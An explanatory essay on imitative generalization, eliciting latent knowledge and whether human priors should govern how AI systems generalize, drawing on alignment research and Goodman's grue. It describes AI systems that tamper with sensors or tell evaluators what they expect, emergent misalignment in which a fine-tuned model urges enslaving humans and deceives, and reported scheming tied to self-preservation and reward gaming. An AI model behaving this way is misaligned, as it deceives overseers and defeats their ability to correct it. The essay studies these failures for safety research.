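# Are Human Priors Good Enough to Govern Superhuman Generalization?

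## What is a human prior, and how could it govern what an AI infers?

A prior measures how plausible each of several hypotheses is before some body of data comes in. A human prior is the plausibility a person assigns to each hypothesis, whether unaided or after help and thought. Training data are often consistent with more than one conclusion. One proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, is to use human judgments of plausibility to decide which conclusion a system applies to new cases. Paul Christiano (2020) set out the idea in *Learning the prior*, and Beth Barnes (2021) restated it more simply in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, with an example about dog photographs.

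In the example, a developer has a set of labelled photographs, D, and wants labels for a second set, D*. The people available to help know dogs in general but not the breeds, and no breed guide exists. Every husky in D stands on snow, while some of the huskies in D* stand on grass. If no other breed in D stands on snow, two rules fit D equally well: a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or a husky is any picture with a lot of white pixels in its lower half. The rules give opposite answers for a husky on grass, and D has no photographs of one to show which rule is right. But a person who has never heard the word "husky" would still find the second rule absurd, since breed names refer to animals and not their surroundings, and this reaction is an unaided human prior.

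Real classifiers do pick up such rules. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained one on 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They had made the classifier bad on purpose, to see whether 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning would notice. After seeing ten sample predictions, two of them wrong, 12 students named the snow or the background as something the classifier might be using. After seeing which parts of each image had led to the prediction, 25 did. The sample is small, but presumably all the students already knew that snow is not part of a wolf. Many of them just couldn't see that the classifier was relying on it, and people can apply a prior only to a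 rule that somebody has put into readable form.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior in numbers

The likelihood of a hypothesis Z is the probability of the data if Z is true, and its posterior is its plausibility given the data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

Suppose D holds 100 photographs, and a person who follows either husky rule labels each one correctly with probability 0.95. The likelihood of D is then 0.95 to the power of 100, about 0.006, under both rules, so D doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose a person assigns prior probability 0.99 to the dog rule and 0.01 to the snow rule, while a neural network behaves as if it assigned 0.2 and 0.8. For a new photograph of a husky on grass, the dog rule gives the label "husky" probability 0.95 and the snow rule gives it 0.05. Averaging over the two rules gives "husky" a probability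 of 0.94 for the person and 0.23 for the network, so they make opposite predictions from the same data and likelihoods.

More photographs of the same kind would not change the odds, but a single labelled husky on grass would favour the dog rule by 19 to 1 and move the network's odds on that rule from 1 to 4 to 19 to 4. The same arithmetic applies to human mistakes. If a person held a wrong rule at 99 to 1, two photographs on which the rules disagree would overturn it (19 times 19 is 361), but without such photographs in D, the error would remain however large D grew. So a prior matters most when the training data lack the cases that would decide between the rules, as happens when nobody can check the answers.

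A network has an inductive bias rather than a list of stated beliefs that would include the 0.2 and the 0.8. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Rohin Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, that one can think of this bias as the method's "prior". Christiano lists some of the things that shape it: training may favour the network with the smallest weights, the one that the optimization procedure reaches most easily, or the one that performs best when units drop out at random. He thinks none of these comes close to what a person would believe after learning from D, and he considers the gap a safety problem as well as a source of error.

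Inductive bias does little harm when the new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, meaning that the same process generates both. If a developer sets aside a random tenth of D and tests on it, a rule that did well on the other nine tenths will do about as well there. The snow rule would pass that test. It fails only under distribution shift, when a different process generates the new cases, as with D*.

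Training on far more data has not solved the problem, at least on the evidence up to 2025. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 real pictures in which some salient feature points to a wrong answer, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. They tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All 15 scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, though the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. Selection explains part of that gap, because the pictures came from questions that one of the 15, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had got wrong. On newly generated pictures with the same misleading features, the best model reached 51%. Researchers were still proposing remedies for background shortcuts in August 2026, for instance in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious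 Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). However, most of the failures in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) were confusions between similar classes, so lower accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not by itself prove that a model is using a snow rule.

Developers can also change an inductive bias. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested two widely used image models, CLIP and SigLIP 2, on Waterbirds, a benchmark that places land birds and water birds on both land and water backgrounds. Without training on the task, both models got about 51% on the hardest combination of bird and background. Zaazou and Thomas then trained the models to represent an object the same way across many random backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose above 90%, even when every bird in the later training set stood on its usual background. This result supports relying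 on better networks, but the improvement came from a human prior that people put in by hand, the knowledge that backgrounds are irrelevant to what a bird is. In a subject where nobody knows what counts as background, developers would not know what to randomize.

### Imitative generalization, step by step

Christiano develops his procedure by starting with an easy case and making it harder. If D and D* are both small, a person can read D, learn from it and forecast the answers to D* without any machine learning. If only D* is large, people can forecast a random sample of it, and a network can learn to imitate them on the rest. In the hard case, D has billions of examples, too many for a person to read, so the forecaster gets a few pages of background instead. This background model, Z, might contain rules for extrapolating trends, general assumptions and estimates of many particular quantities.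 The forecaster takes Z as given, and the remaining problem is to find the right Z.

Barnes's name for the method is imitative generalization, and it runs as follows.

1. People read candidate versions of Z and judge how plausible each is on its face. For the dogs, Z is a set of labelling instructions. A model learns to imitate these judgments and so supplies Prior(Z).
2. People assume that a given Z is true, look at one question x from D, and judge how probable each answer y is. A model learns to imitate these judgments too and supplies P(y | x, Z).
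3. A search looks for the Z with the highest score:

   log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), summed over every pair (x, y) in D.

As the search reaches new versions of Z, people judge some of those too, and the two models train on the new judgments.
4. People use the winning version, Z*, to answer a sample of questions from D*.
5. A last model learns to imitate those answers, then labels the rest of D*.

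The score is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The posterior of Z is its prior times the probability of D given Z, divided by a constant that is the same for every Z and so does not affect the choice. If the examples are independent, the probability of D is a product over examples, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms and the numbers used above, the scores for the two husky rules come out like this:

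| Rule | Log-likelihood of D | Score with the human prior | Score with the network's inductive bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, wolf-like dog | −5.13 | −5.14 | −6.74 |
| White pixels below | −5.13 | −9.73 | −5.35 |

The search returns the dog rule in the third column and the snow rule in the fourth. So in step 4 the labeller sees a husky on grass, along with a description of a wolf-like dog, and says "husky".

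A person never has to consider more than one example at a time, because the machine does the summing over D. People also don't have to put a number on the tiny probability of a page of instructions, because Barnes has them compare two versions of Z, or two answers, and fits the models to the comparisons. The dogs are only an illustration, as she points out. In practice, an employer would give the workers a breed guide or let them study D and make notes. The method is worth using only when the pattern in D is too complicated for people to learn that way.

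The model in step 2 imitates people and never trains on the true labels in D. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, doubted that the model could be limited to imitation, because a model that learned facts about the world would predict better, and Z might then contribute little that a person could recognize. Christiano answered that the model gains nothing from such facts because it is trained only to predict what a person would say given Z. Knowledge about the data therefore has to go into Z, where people can read and judge it. This also distinguishes the method from asking an ordinary forecasting network to explain its forecasts. The network's explanation might have no connection with how it reached a forecast, whereas the score of Z depends on how well people predict when they rely on it.

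It is not entirely clear whether Z stands for one hypothesis or a distribution over several. Christiano wants it to express a full posterior, with entries such as "R0 is uniform between 2 and 3" (R0 being the number of people whom one case of a disease infects), and a penalty for departing from the person's prior then replaces log Prior(Z). In an April 2021 interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, Barnes also said the aim is not a single best guess. But the formula as written selects the single most probable Z, and *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition, finds it hard to see what else one could infer from the concrete versions of the scheme. In the husky example the difference is small, since the single best rule gives 0.95 and the average over both rules gives 0.94. If people had split 60 to 40 between the two rules, the single best rule would still give 0.95 for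 the husky on grass, while the average would give 0.59, so a system that used only the best rule would leave out its overseers' doubt.

A worse problem, raised in the same interview, is that Z could be the instruction to give whatever answer a certain large neural network gives. People who follow it do very well on D, but the network's inductive bias then still determines their answers on D*. Barnes answered that the human prior must penalize this Z enough that any version exposing some of the network's structure scores higher. That is difficult because the prior enters the score only once, while the likelihood enters once per example. If D has a million examples and the network's answers are better by 0.01 on each in log-probability, the instruction gains 10,000 points, and a prior of one in a million subtracts fewer than 14. So either people must give it a prior far below anything they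 would normally express, or there must be a readable Z that predicts almost as well as the network.

Barnes called imitative generalization "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". On AXRP she said that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work", although she thought the direction was right. Searching over long texts is hard because text has no gradient for an optimizer to follow, and words may not express well what a network has learned about images or protein folding. Z may also grow too large for anyone to read, and the people judging it would then need AI assistance.

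### What the method secures, and rare failures

In this scheme, people carry out the step from D to D*. The networks only interpolate between human judgments, and they train on cases from the same distribution as the ones they later handle. A commenter on Christiano's post asked whether the problem remains, since a network that imitates people still has its own inductive bias. Christiano replied that developers can draw as many samples from D* as they like, and that networks do well in that regime. If the last model labels a photograph oddly, developers can also check it by having a person with Z* label the same photograph. They can't do this for a network trained only on D and then applied to D*, because there is no trustworthy label for comparison.

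Sampling can miss rare failures, however. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, described a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N further questions from the same pool. Suppose each of the model's answers has a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic. The chance that none appears in training is about 90%. Over the 10N later questions, the expected number of catastrophic answers is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Christiano agreed that the method gives only "a bound on average quality" and that something else has to deal with failures too rare to appear in training. He defended it by arguing that developers who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one cannot yet look for rare failures. That seems right, but the method is then only one part of a safety case, and a developer who needs every answer to be safe, not just most of them, would still need a way to deal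 with rare failures.

In the same discussion, he also conceded that the questions asked in actual use will drift away from the sample, as they do with any deployed network, and that the final model will remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool it. Barnes expects correct labels on D* if the models can learn human judgments well, but the judgments they imitate are those of people who hold Z*. If those people's prior favoured the wrong Z, and nothing in D corrects it, the final model will reproduce their mistake.

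### The SmartVault and latent knowledge

In the husky example, people could tell the right label once they had a sensible rule. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a harder kind of case. An AI system operates the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looks perfect. Since the predictor correctly forecasts that video, something in its internal computation must reflect the tampering. This information is its latent knowledge,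 and the problem is to extract it as true answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious approach is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor and train it on questions about simple scenes in which people are sure what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would pass that training. A direct translator translates the predictor's information about the scene into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, for example, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person would conclude, and reports that. The two give the same answers in simple scenes. But if the diamond is gone and the camera still shows it, then when asked whether the diamond is in the vault,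 the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

These reporters raise the husky problem again, with simple scenes as D and undetectable tampering as D*. Both have the same error on the training set, so choosing between them requires something other than the data. In one respect this case is worse than the dogs, because the people who label the simple scenes may make mistakes. If they ever do, the human simulator copies the mistake and the direct translator doesn't, so the human simulator scores better.

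Imitative generalization and the human simulator both answer as a person would, but they differ in what the imitated person knows. The human simulator reproduces someone who has only watched the video, while imitative generalization aims to reproduce someone who has Z* and through it, if all goes well, everything useful that the predictor learned from D. Christiano and colleagues grant that the technical difficulties of this strategy might have solutions, but they still find a case in which it fails. The Z that predicts the video best might describe the world entirely in unfamiliar terms, with nothing in it that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People could use it to predict every frame and be no closer to knowing whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues think that people might come to recognize which parts of such a description correspond to familiar objects, perhaps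 after a few years of study, but they had no account of how anyone would tell that a proposed correspondence was right.

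## Why not leave generalization to the network?

The alternative to this work is to train a network on D in the ordinary way, apply it to D*, and correct whatever goes wrong. Christiano argued against this in a 2020 essay, *Better priors as a safety problem*. *Notes on Learning the Prior* restates his thesis that naively fitting a network to data uses the "wrong" prior and that this is a safety issue. Christiano acknowledges that needing more data because of a poor prior would hurt careful and careless developers alike if both use networks. That alone wouldn't make a poor prior dangerous, so he uses universal priors, an idea from the theory of ideal prediction, to show a worse problem.

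### Universal priors and the agents inside them

A universal prior covers so many hypotheses that no computable rival can do much better in the long run. Formally, P is universal if for every computable prior Q there is a constant c, greater than zero, such that

P(x) > c · Q(x) for every possible sequence of data x.

The constant may depend on Q but not on x. Taking logarithms to base 2 and changing signs gives

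−log P(x) < −log Q(x) + log(1/c).

The left side is P's total loss in bits when it predicts x item by item, where giving the right answer a probability of one half adds one bit. So P's loss exceeds Q's by at most log(1/c) bits, however long x is. The classic universal prior is the distribution of outputs from a randomly chosen program. It gives a hypothesis that takes n bits to write as a program a weight of about 2^−n, and c for that hypothesis is about the same.

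With enough data, any two universal priors therefore reach the same conclusions, but with little data the guarantee can be useless. If n is 1,000, P may lose 1,000 bits more than Q, which is as many as someone would lose by tossing a coin for each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A network of fixed size is not strictly a universal prior, but Christiano thinks the same points apply to it in practice because networks can represent a very broad class of functions.

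His next premise is that a universal prior can represent the same belief in two ways. A direct model describes the world. An indirect model describes something else that predicts the world, such as an interpreter for a better programming language followed by a program in that language. Suppose a direct description of the world takes 10,000 bits in the original language, while the interpreter takes 500 bits and the world takes 6,000 bits in the better language. The indirect model then needs only 6,500 bits, so its prior weight is 2^3,500 times that of the direct model. If both models have made the same predictions so far, the data leaves this ratio unchanged.

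An agent could do the interpreter's job, since an agent can reason before it sees any data. Christiano's simplest example is "I think, therefore I am". If a reasoner keeps only hypotheses that explain its existence and under which its choices matter, it rules out most random programs and so gives the real world a higher probability. It can also work out which ways of specifying a world are sensible. If it takes A bits to specify the agent and B bits to encode the data under the agent's prior, the indirect model is shorter whenever A + B is less than the length of the direct description. Christiano believes this holds for realistic data and that indirect models will dominate.

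If he is right, a network's apparent forecast about the world is the output of a program that is trying to forecast well, possibly to serve its own goals. Rohin Shah's summary of the argument identifies two harms. First, the program may generalize differently from people when conditions change, perhaps catastrophically. Second, ordinary training rewards predictions of things people can measure, but people's goals depend partly on things they can't. Developers who want an AI to pursue those goals must do extra work to extract information about what they can't measure, and developers who skip that work gain a competitive advantage.

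Christiano proposes giving the whole system a prior so good that no agent inside it can do better. He thinks any weaker prior is unstable, because training will keep producing improvements on it that developers have to suppress. He judges a prior against the one people really endorse, which nobody can write down. It seems absurd under the endorsed prior to conclude that the world is some rational agent's dream, since there is no reason to expect the agent to give the real world a higher probability than the right prior does. No actual network can compute the endorsed prior, so he asks only that the system come as close as its computing power allows.

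Unaided human judgment often won't meet this requirement. If a network can learn a better prior about protein folding than any biologist has, a system built on the biologist's unaided judgments is unstable in the way Christiano describes. One example is the instruction to copy a large network's answers, which Barnes had to penalize in the search for Z. So the argument supports a prior that people endorse and that also predicts as well as anything training could find.

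The argument is also speculative, because it is about random programs, and training does not pick networks at random. Christiano said it was unclear how serious the problem would be in practice. He considered it a huge theoretical obstacle with a reasonable chance of mattering, and he wanted a solution that would not depend on unknown facts about future AI.

### Emergent misalignment

It is hard to test whether a network contains an agent with its own prior, but easier to test whether training settles on generalizations that nobody endorsed. Emergent misalignment is a well-studied example. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow data set that taught it to write insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, on tasks unrelated to code, the model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave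 malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect did not appear when the data included a benign reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security.

A follow-up in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes many aspects of the phenomenon as unresolved. Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with jailbroken models, which had been fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests and did so without becoming broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave misaligned answers across many subjects, so a developer who tested only for refusals could easily have missed the change. A press summary from Nature Asia reports the effect in both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba Cloud. According to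 the summary, the researchers suggest that training on one kind of bad behaviour reinforces that type of behaviour elsewhere.

The training data in these experiments fits both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly in general". In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why training arrives at the broad rule. They found that the network can also represent the narrow rule, and it learned that rule when they added a loss based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Such a penalty can keep training from changing behaviour that developers want to preserve. The broad rule had lower loss than the narrow one, was more robust to perturbations, and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text it first trained on. The two rules were therefore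 not exactly tied on the training objective, unlike the two husky rules.

These experiments support Christiano's claim that networks generalize in ways people do not endorse, but they are weaker evidence that the network's prior was alien. A person who read many programs with hidden security holes, and no explanation, might also conclude that the programmer meant harm, and would drop the idea on learning that the programs came from a security course. A human prior might therefore have predicted the broad misbehaviour. People would still have rejected that behaviour, and the KL penalty lets them put this preference into training. They could do so because they could read the model's answers and see what was wrong with them, which they can't do with the hardest questions in D*.

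### Would other safeguards be enough?

Shah saw the appeal of imitative generalization but doubted that developers would need it. Even if a system had every incentive to answer as people would, it might do so only as a means to something else, such as gaining power. So developers would still have to solve inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue its training objective. Shah suggested that whatever solves inner alignment may also fix unsafe priors, in which case developers could keep using ordinary networks, which are much easier to train.

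He may well be right if the danger is an agent with its own goals inside the network. But a network with no goals of its own could still learn the snow rule and label huskies by their backgrounds, and a search for agents with their own goals would find nothing. Methods for inner alignment also rely on human judgment. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano described searching for inputs that lead a system to propose something terrible, then training the system against such proposals. He pointed out that this requires a way to assess whether a proposed action would be catastrophic.

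Christiano hoped that better generalization would help with inner alignment, the reverse of what Shah suggested. In the interview, he described using gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, to find a "reference manual" for people instead of an agent with the same knowledge and its own intentions. He hoped the manual would be smaller than a scheming AI with all that knowledge built in, though he found it "very unclear" whether anyone could do this. By his account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment, doubts that knowledge and intention can be separated, because it thinks intelligence develops only to serve some goal.

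Christiano also told Filan it was fairly plausible that the best alignment practices of the time would be enough if a competent team applied them well, or would at least work until AI systems could take over the research. So he did not think a better prior was essential, even while he was working on one.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, made a different objection in a December 2025 talk. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange drives, and that superintelligent systems of this kind will take over and leave a world without value. Carlsmith finds strange drives plausible, but argues that they imply only that a system will behave oddly on some inputs outside its training. For a catastrophe, the odd behaviour would have to occur on the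 inputs that matter and be of the particular kind that leads a system to seize power. He thinks the book does not establish that either condition will be met.

He thinks AI systems might be like image classifiers. An attacker can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier calls it a school bus, a mistake no person would make, yet classifiers do decently on many pictures unlike the ones they trained on. He also thinks that systems only as reliable as those of 2025 but somewhat more capable could already help people solve the remaining problems. He complained that some pessimists count every alignment failure as evidence and ignore the successes. He said that, as of that talk, AIs had schemed in ways related to self-preservation and reward gaming, but nobody had seen an AI reason that its values were alien to humanity's and that it should therefore take over. He added that he would change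 his mind if such reasoning appeared.

A member of the audience objected that future systems may search much harder for the best option, and that such a search finds the inputs on which learned behaviour is odd. Carlsmith agreed that this was a good place to look. He granted that searching for the picture a classifier rates most cat-like can produce something weird, though ChatGPT just draws a cat when asked for the most cat-like picture possible.

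The objection seems stronger than his reply to it. Suppose one plan in a million has a fault that makes its outcome look perfect to the AI system judging it. A plan picked at random will almost never have the fault, but a search that scores a million random plans will more likely than not find at least one that does and rank it at the top. The SmartVault chooses its actions with this kind of search, so the judging system's accuracy on typical inputs is little evidence of its accuracy on the plan selected.

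Carlsmith does not claim that imperfect generalization is safe in general. He wants researchers to build an empirical science of it by training systems in various ways and testing them on new distributions, but he concedes that scheming systems could mislead such tests. The tests also work only if people can score the answers on the new distribution. His argument therefore works best for the next few generations of AI, on tasks that people can still check. He says that building deeply alien superintelligence should scare people.

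### Drawing on what the network already knows

Other researchers expect that people will eventually be unable to provide the labels, and rely on the network to guide generalization instead. A network trained on a large amount of text may represent which statements are true, since this helps it predict text, and a little more training might then be enough to make it report them. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, in the hope that it will learn the task without the supervisor's errors. Easy-to-hard methods train a model on questions that people can answer and rely on it to generalize to harder ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no external labels.

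The last two approaches have done well on standard tests, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, outperformed direct questioning on ten language data sets. Another, internal coherence maximization, looks for the set of true and false labels that are most logically consistent and best predict one another. With small training sets, a model trained on these labels did as well as one trained on correct labels.

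Contrast-consistent search works on a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For each claim, researchers write one prompt ending in "yes" and one ending in "no", and record the activations at the last word of each, φ⁺ and φ⁻. They subtract the average "yes" activation from every φ⁺ and the average "no" activation from every φ⁻, so the remainder should mostly reflect whether the claim is right. They then look for a direction w along which the two activations in a pair lie far apart on opposite sides. The truth score of a claim is w · (φ⁺ − φ⁻), using the adjusted activations.

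Truth satisfies this condition, since "yes" and "no" can't both be correct. But so does any other property that is true of one answer and false of the other, such as being the answer a typical person would give. The method therefore tends to find whichever of these properties stands out most in the activations. Which one stands out depends on the network's inductive bias, and it isn't guaranteed to be truth.

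Canavan and colleagues, from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the MATS research programme, tested what happens when some other property stands out. They gave each method a language model pretrained only on text, along with unlabelled hard examples, labelled easy examples, or both. They used the true labels of a separate test set only for scoring. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and they had to answer without reasoning step by step. The easy-to-hard method trained on simple statements that one thing is larger than another.

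In one group of tests, Canavan and colleagues took school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a distracting feature to one of the two, chosen at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with extra punctuation and by less than 2 with a change of grammatical tense. The researchers suspect that agreement lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

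The same thing happened with features that occur naturally. On a set of political statements, the methods were prompted to detect either factual correctness or political leaning. When prompted for correctness, nearly every method still gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. The one exception combined the scores of many directions found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Its success did not carry over to online comments, where most methods prompted to detect sexually explicit comments tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. So most methods picked out a different property from the one people had requested in plain words.

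In another group of tests, on rare dangers, the methods had to rank malicious computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones after training on examples that were almost all safe. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random malicious example above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard method scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On the mathematics problems, two unsupervised methods did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, and clearly worse when every one was right.

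The last test mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in truth scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean equal confidence on both kinds of question. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that separated right from wrong mathematics answers with an AUROC above 0.8. In their March 2026 post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they add that one method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

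Canavan and colleagues also tried combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, and pooling many directions in the hope that one tracks truth. Both helped in some cases, but no technique performed reliably on all three challenges. The evidence is limited because the models are small by 2026 standards, some of the data sets are artificial, and the researchers did not test weak-to-strong training or any method that changes the model's own weights. They say weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to those of the techniques they tested, which is a reason to suspect that weak-to-strong methods are also unreliable but does not show that they are.

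Still, good scores on standard benchmarks are not enough to justify using these methods on questions that nobody can check. If a method starts tracking political leaning in real use, there will be no correct labels to reveal it, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure may go unnoticed until it becomes a catastrophe.

### What correct feedback cannot settle

Developers might try to avoid all this by giving only correct feedback. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine how far that would get them. They model training with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what causes what, with separate nodes for an agent's decisions and for the rewards it receives. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the one the agent itself considers most probable. With Y for the quantity in question and o for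 what the agent observes, the answer y is honest when

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ,

where the agent's own model of the world supplies the probabilities. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is honest when he repeats one of their rare mistakes, although his call is false.

Encouragingly, they prove that under suitable conditions, an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if the agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the answer. Rewarding truth then also rewards honesty, but only where the person or system scoring the answers can tell what is true.

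The next theorem concerns evaluators whose mistakes an agent can learn to predict. Suppose that 3% of the training programs contain a flaw that the grader always overlooks. As with mislabelled scenes in the SmartVault, an agent that predicts the grader's verdict then scores better than one that reports the flaw. A grader who is wrong at random on 5% of programs does not create this incentive, because the correct verdict is still the most likely one on every program. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the mistakes are predictable, every robustly capable agent, meaning one that earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution in question, is dishonest. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a generalization of the human simulator.

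Their main result assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator, like the SmartVault's two reporters, then do equally well in training and differ only where the evaluator is wrong. If the training strategy doesn't favor either one, it may produce the evaluation simulator, and no amount of correct feedback of the same kind can rule this out.

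The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not estimate its probability. Friedl and colleagues use "indifferent" to mean that, as far as the developers know, the algorithm might produce either agent. Real training does have an inductive bias, and evidence that it favours honest agents would remove this assumption. Research on why training produces one generalization rather than another, such as that of Soligo and colleagues, could in principle supply such evidence. The stress test's results are discouraging, since the features that most methods found were often not truth. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine the network's internals instead of only rewarding its behaviour.

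Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they leave out the case where nothing in the AI's model corresponds to a diamond. Their result also bears on imitative generalization, because its last model is designed to be an evaluation simulator, with a person who has Z* as the evaluator.

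## Does reflective endorsement make an inference correct?

A model that imitates a well-informed evaluator gives correct answers only if the evaluator would. How hard this condition is to meet depends on what makes an answer correct. Christiano measures a prior against the one people really endorse, and a reader could take him to mean that there is no further standard. On this reading, the constitutive claim, being correct just means having people's reflective endorsement, the approval they would give after more information, argument and time. Two other claims about human priors are easy to confuse with this one. The accuracy claim is that human priors tend to pick the true hypothesis. The safety claim is that they pick a hypothesis people can inspect and trust, where trust means confidence that it has no hidden aims and that people will notice when it fails.

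Any one of these can hold without the other two. Suppose the constitutive claim is right about whether people may use pigs in medical experiments, so that only what they would endorse on reflection settles the question. Their unaided judgments might still be mostly habits that reflection would reverse, and an AI system might apply those judgments through a rule too complicated for anyone to read. A sailor who can sense a coming storm but can't say what he noticed has accuracy alone. His forecast is right if the storm comes, whatever anyone would endorse, and nobody can inspect his rule. A town that closes its flood gate whenever the river reaches three metres may have safety alone. The residents can read the rule and override it, but it may predict floods poorly, and their approval doesn't make it more accurate.

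An argument for one claim may not support the others. Christiano's worry about agents inside a universal prior is mainly a reason to want safety. Barnes also needs accuracy, because she expects people who hold Z* to label D* correctly.

### Grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that observations alone cannot choose between hypotheses. He invented a colour word, "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines in this way for some future time t:

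x is grue if and only if x is examined before t and is green, or x is not examined before t and is blue.

All the emeralds examined so far are green. They are also grue, because t has not arrived. As with the two husky rules, the cases people have seen can't help them choose, because every observation fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses make different predictions about any emerald first examined after t. The grue hypothesis doesn't require any stone to change colour, since an emerald that stayed buried until after t would have been blue all along.

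Whether a term's definition mentions a time depends on which terms the speaker starts with, so mentioning a time doesn't make "grue" artificial. Goodman made this point by adding a partner term, "bleen", for things examined before t and blue, or not so examined and green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen. The two languages are symmetrical, so no rule about the form of a definition can separate good terms from bad ones. A preference for short descriptions has the same problem, since the length of a description also depends on the language.

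Goodman's own solution relies on how people have used terms in the past. A term is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another term for the same things, to extend what they had observed to new cases. "Green" has a long record of such use, so it is better entrenched than "grue", which has none. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched terms overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible, meaning fit to extend to new cases, if it has some positive instances, no counterexamples and some unexamined cases, and if it overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it.

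Entrenchment is in effect a human prior, inherited with language. Applied to AI, it would favour a hypothesis in familiar words over one in a network's own terms whenever both fit the data equally well, unless the network's terms derived from familiar ones. That might be good for safety, since people could read the hypothesis, but the words' long record of use does not show that the hypothesis is true.

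Goodman argued that people justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it fits the inferences they accept. If a rule and an inference conflict, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls later called the resulting agreement between rules and inferences reflective equilibrium. Goodman did not think people could justify inductive rules in any deeper way. David Hume had asked why anyone should expect past regularities to continue, and Goodman replied that even the rules of deductive logic have no justification of the kind Hume wanted.

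This is a theory of what justifies an inference, and Goodman denied that anyone could know in advance which predictions would come true. If someone predicts that the next emerald will be green and digs up a blue one, the prediction was justified but wrong. The constitutive claim follows from Goodman's theory only if being correct is nothing more than being justified.

### No free lunch

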